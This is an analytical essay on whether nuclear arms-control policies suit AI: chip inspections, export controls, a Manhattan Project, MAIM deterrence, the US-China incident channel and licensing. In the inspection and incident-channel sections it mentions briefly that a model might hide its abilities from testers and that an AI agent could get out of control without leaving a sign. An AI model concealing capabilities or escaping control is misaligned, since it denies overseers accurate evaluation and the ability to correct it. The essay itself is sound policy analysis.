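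Most of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons make AI harder to control. AI is easy to copy, private developers are building it in a hurry, its use is widespread, and AI agents can act on their own, which is also a danger that bombs don't pose. Defenders of the comparison and several of its critics both make this point. Klyman and Piliero think today's policymakers can hope for only a fraction of the success their predecessors had with nuclear weapons, and according to the Foreign Affairs article, the differences show how much harder AI will be to govern.

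Horowitz and Kahn come closer to the second mistake when they write that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is true, but the 1918 influenza virus wasn't a weapon either. It copied itself, needed no scarce material, and killed tens of millions of people. But they also say the risk of AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction deserves to be taken seriously, and their main claim is about which institutions would work, not whether AI is harmless.

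Some differences make AI safer than nuclear weapons. A city has almost no defence against a nuclear missile, and more missiles don't provide one, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners repair them. A company can also test a model in stages and stop if it finds a problem, while a country that wants to know whether its bomb works has to detonate one or trust its calculations. These advantages depend on developers finding problems before the weights leave the company's control, and they help little against someone who has already copied the weights.

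## Do the policies borrowed from nuclear history follow from the comparison?

A policy from nuclear history can work for AI even if the two technologies are very different, as long as AI has the feature that made the policy work. Inspections, for instance, require something that inspectors can count. Five borrowed policies come up most often, and each depends on a different feature.

| Policy | Nuclear original | AI version | What AI must share |
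|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The IAEA checks declared nuclear material | Inspectors check large stocks of AI chips | A countable input that dangerous projects need |
| Non-proliferation | Suppliers restrict nuclear exports | Limits on selling advanced chips | An input that suppliers can keep scarce |
| Manhattan Project | A secret project to build the bomb first | A national programme to reach advanced AI first | A finish line, and a lasting prize for crossing it first |
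| Deterrence | Threats to retaliate against a nuclear attack | Threats to disable a rival's AI project | A forbidden act that rivals can see and would respond to |
| Licensing | A reactor's operator must show that it is safe | A developer must show that its model is safe | A risk that someone can estimate beforehand |

### An inspection agency

People who agree on little else support an "IAEA for AI". The think tank CIRSD names Sam Altman and Gary Marcus as supporters, and lists several nuclear specialists who advise against copying the IAEA model closely. Hatz found similar caution among scholars, many of whom point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules and that AI develops faster than institutions do.

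Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made a detailed case that inspection could work. He first described nuclear inspections. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit those sites to measure the material and check that each plant's layout matches the owner's description. To find secret sites, they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. They can investigate a suspect site much more easily if the country has signed an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol.

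Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of any nuclear inspection system. An earlier version of the IAEA's system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments strengthened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb. The record of the strongest systems is encouraging but limited, because they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that caught only half of all cheats would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also leaves out any cheating that inspectors never discovered.

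For AI, Baker considers only rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. One such rule would stop training if a model's hacking ability reached a set level on an agreed test. Inspectors would check that nobody had moved chips to undeclared sites or tampered with them. In a related proposal, Yonadav Shavit explains how the chips could provide evidence. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a short part of the run to see whether they got the same snapshot. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

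Companies and governments would worry about spies. Baker replies that nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about the same as countries already accept for nuclear inspections, or less. But his optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing a company's data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. The superpowers also started small, inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

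The main objection is that inspectors would measure the wrong thing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, whereas nobody has a comparable way to detect harm from an AI system before it happens. Baker's example, a hacking test, has this weakness because a model might hide its abilities from the testers.

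A simpler rule on the amount of computing used in training would avoid this problem. Nuclear inspectors track the material a bomb requires, without measuring a government's intentions, and chip inspectors could likewise track the computing a large training run requires, without judging the finished model. The rule would work only while dangerous models need large data centres to train, and it would do nothing about a stolen copy. Baker acknowledges that governments would have to keep updating the threshold as algorithms improve.

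Countries also have to want the inspections. In 2023 Baker thought they would accept less intrusion than in the nuclear case, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and proposes postponing superintelligence by treaty, but concedes that the political will for one doesn't exist yet.

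### Keeping chips from rivals

Unlike inspections, a refusal to sell doesn't need the other country's consent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main nuclear exporters responded by agreeing on common rules for what they would sell and on what conditions.

The closest American equivalent for AI was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have let close allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the chips from countries such as China. It would also have covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to NIPP (2026), a national security think tank, the Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that it "would have stifled American innovation".

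The remaining chip controls mainly concern China, and in late 2026 Americans were still arguing about whether to tighten them, as Dario Amodei wanted, or to let Nvidia sell more chips there, as Jensen Huang wanted. Because these controls target one great rival, they are more like CoCom, the Western arrangement that restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, than like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep the bomb from other countries. An embargo like CoCom can slow a rival without its agreement, but it gives the rival no reason to accept limits of its own.

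In a 2025 report that Hatz reviews, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn that rivals will find an AI plan that locks in one country's lead as unfair as the Soviet Union found the Baruch Plan.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to be a counterexample, since nearly every country joined even though it locked in the lead of five. But most of the others had little prospect of matching the superpowers, and they got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than to theirs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that America has the advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

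China has also proposed an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang called for in July 2025. It would promote shared technology and common rules. NIPP considers these proposals familiar and thinks the institution itself is what matters. A country that can't buy American chips has an obvious reason to be interested in an organization that promotes shared technology.

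Supporters of export controls could respond by adding the bargain that today's controls lack. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Countries that joined would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. Critics object that a club of rich countries would deepen the divide between those with the technology and those without. Even a generous bargain might not attract China. Boudreaux and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, and they think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

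### A second Manhattan Project

Some American officials would rather use a lead in chips to get further ahead. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the US-China Commission proposed in 2024 resembles the original less than its name suggests. The Commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Defense Department to give their equipment its highest priority rating. These companies would go on selling to the public, whereas the wartime project belonged to the army and worked in secret to make one product for one customer.

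Other officials have used the name for different things. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race as a whole "Manhattan Project 2". In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research using AI and the national laboratories' data. In the order launching it, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

All of this assumes that there is a finish line and that crossing it first brings an advantage. The first atomic test, in July 1945, proved that the bomb worked, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Even with the bomb, the American monopoly lasted only four years. People can also keep racing after their original reason is gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

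Gibbons examined the comparison in War on the Rocks in September 2026, focusing on command, safety and the Manhattan Project framing. She notes that officers can refuse a president's order to launch nuclear weapons if it breaks the laws of armed conflict, whereas the head of an AI company faces few checks. She therefore wants regulation that applies to every developer. On safety, she argues that if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need to be as secure as warheads, which may mean delaying their release and strictly limiting AI that improves itself. Such measures are hard to combine with a race to develop AI. She begins her discussion of the Manhattan Project with Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt his biggest regret.

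Supporters of a national project can reply that it would be safer than the present competition between companies, because it would have no domestic rival to beat. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how such a project might work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every mental task. The project's board would approve firm limits on what AI systems could do on their own, and oversight would become stricter as AI sped up the research. These safeguards are sensible for a project that can wait, but if its purpose is to beat China, its managers will face the same pressure to cut corners as the companies do now.

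Experts also disagree about the effects of racing to build AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Miles Brundage warns that competition leads to cutting corners, while Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between countries more stable by ending the uncertainty that comes before AGI. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt Kreps's argument. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the uncertainty about whether Moscow could build a bomb, and President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

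### Threatening a rival's data centres

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a different way to deal with a race. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), each country would deter the others from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

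| Step | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack | Each side can damage the other's AI projects |
| 2 | Each side can detect an attack and tell who launched it | Each side can detect a rival's bid for dominance |
| 3 | The victim retaliates | The threatened side sabotages the project |
| 4 | Expecting this, neither side attacks | Expecting this, neither side makes the bid |

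The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think countries would have reason to threaten it because a rival might rush and lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might let its first owner dominate others, for example by disabling enemy command systems.

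Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds. In this respect MAIM is more like the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, which AI Frontiers mentions as a sign of how much a country's first bomb matters. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

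Detection is difficult because a satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph can't show what the computers are training. A better algorithm may leave no visible trace. Spies could help, as they helped the Soviet Union follow the Manhattan Project, but they can be wrong. If a government reviewed a rival's progress every month and had a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each time, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

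The threat also needs a clear red line, but AI improves gradually, so two governments could disagree about whether a particular model was a bid for dominance. One might mistake an ordinary commercial project for such a bid and attack it. A rival could also advance in steps too small to seem worth a war, until it was too late to stop it.

Deterrence also requires a believable threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow progress without stopping it for good. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. This is awkward for MAIM because the proposal also calls for developers to secure their model weights, and defences against theft will also keep out many saboteurs.

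An uncertain threat can still have some effect. A government that saw even a moderate chance of losing an enormously expensive project might prefer to negotiate. Countries may also sabotage each other's AI whether or not it is official policy. *Against racing to AGI* considers deterrence most important if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is close. But James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that the nuclear powers would still be vulnerable to each other's weapons after AGI. If he is right, reaching AGI second would be less dangerous than MAIM's proponents assume, and countries would have less reason to risk war over a data centre.

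People can also draw the opposite policy from the Cold War. Hatz cites a 2022 work by Seth Baum and colleagues, who suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks important AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. They would use deterrence to protect the data centres that MAIM puts at risk. The choice between the two policies depends on whether a rival's progress or an attack on its computers is the greater danger, and we can't learn that from nuclear history.

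### The US–China incident channel

Countries that might mistake an accident for an attack have good reason to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 25 September the White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

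InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that the channel might be used, for example, if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

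The channel resembles a 1971 agreement more closely than the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, to which reporters often compare it. In the agreement, the two superpowers promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and lead to war. AI accidents may be easier to hide than nuclear ones. In 1986 Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the disaster, whereas an AI agent that got out of control might leave no sign that foreigners could recognise. Triolo adds that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it would know about them.

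The two governments went somewhat further in November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI must never take major military action without human involvement, according to Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*.

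That would be broader than the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in late 2024, which covered only decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. But nobody has explained how either side would check the other's compliance. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes such promises in general for this reason, since countries have no agreed definition of human involvement and no way to hold each other to account.

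Officials have seldom presented the channel as a Cold War idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) has "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline, but the American and Chinese statements it quotes mention no such precedent, and neither do Bessent's reported remarks. The closest reference comes from the Shenzhen meeting. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two sides agreed to draw up a plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and "strategic stability" is a term from nuclear diplomacy. American officials have mentioned the bomb much more readily when talking about winning the AI race.

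The case for the channel requires only that an accident in one country could hurt the other and that both would want to hear about it early, so it doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison. McGuire thought the September summit might have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow, but that talking could still help each side understand the risks.

### Licences for dangerous models

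The rules on reporting that Triolo mentions are a modest form of domestic regulation. A stricter form comes from nuclear power, where a company has to show that a reactor would be safe before it may run it. American regulators aim for serious damage to a reactor's core no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of its parts:

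chance of losing cooling = chance that the main pump fails × chance that the backup fails too

If the main pump fails once in 100 years and the backup fails one time in 100 when it is needed, the reactor loses cooling about once in 10,000 years. The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators.

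Hatz reports a proposal by Akash Wasil and colleagues to apply the same principle, which they call "affirmative safety", to AI. A developer would have to show that certain risks were below limits set in advance. But AI models, unlike reactors, have no separate parts such as pumps with known failure rates, and a test can miss behaviour that appears only after release. A regulator might therefore have to either refuse every advanced model or approve some on weak evidence.

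Opponents also blame licensing for the decline of American reactor building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012, and the two reactors it then approved in Georgia opened about seven years late at more than twice the expected cost. Meanwhile, power companies burned a lot of coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Delaying AI could also do harm if it held up medical research or better defences against hackers.

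Licensing is only part of the explanation for this decline. American power companies were cancelling orders from the mid-1970s, as demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. South Korea also licenses reactors, yet it opened more than twenty between 1978 and 2012. The American experience is a better argument against slow and unpredictable reviews than against licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but an 18-month review would still be very slow for AI companies, which often replace a model within a year.

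An AI licence could therefore be required only for models that reach a dangerous level of ability, for example in hacking or biology, and not for ordinary chatbots. The regulator could have a fixed deadline for its decision. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues that the United States needs clear federal rules to keep its lead. Hatz also describes research on nuclear liability law, which generally makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits what it has to pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar law for AI would give developers a financial reason to be careful even when regulators can't estimate the risk, although insurers would also have difficulty estimating it when they set a price.

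Licensing applies a common principle of safety regulation, so the case for it doesn't depend on any special resemblance between AI and the bomb. Drug companies and aircraft makers also have to show that their products are safe before they sell them. But there is no reliable way to measure the risk from AI, and borrowing from medicine or aviation wouldn't provide one.

### Which borrowings rest on a shared feature?

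*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that international governance modeled on nuclear governance may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that people can monitor. Training the largest models meets at least the last two conditions today, which supports inspections and limits on chip sales. Running a stolen copy of a model meets neither of those two, because a small group could afford the computers and hide them. For AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain, Vermeer recommends looking at the rules for genetic engineering instead.

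The deterrence proposal MAIM rests on a real similarity, since the countries that lead in AI are rivals and fear one another's success. But nuclear deterrence also had a clear red line and a threat that both sides believed, and nobody has shown how to get either for AI. Incident reporting and licensing are reasonable even for people who reject the nuclear comparison completely. The Manhattan Project comparison rests on the image alone, because officials have applied the name to contracts for private companies, a commercial race and a scientific research programme, none of which has the original's secrecy, single customer or definite end point.
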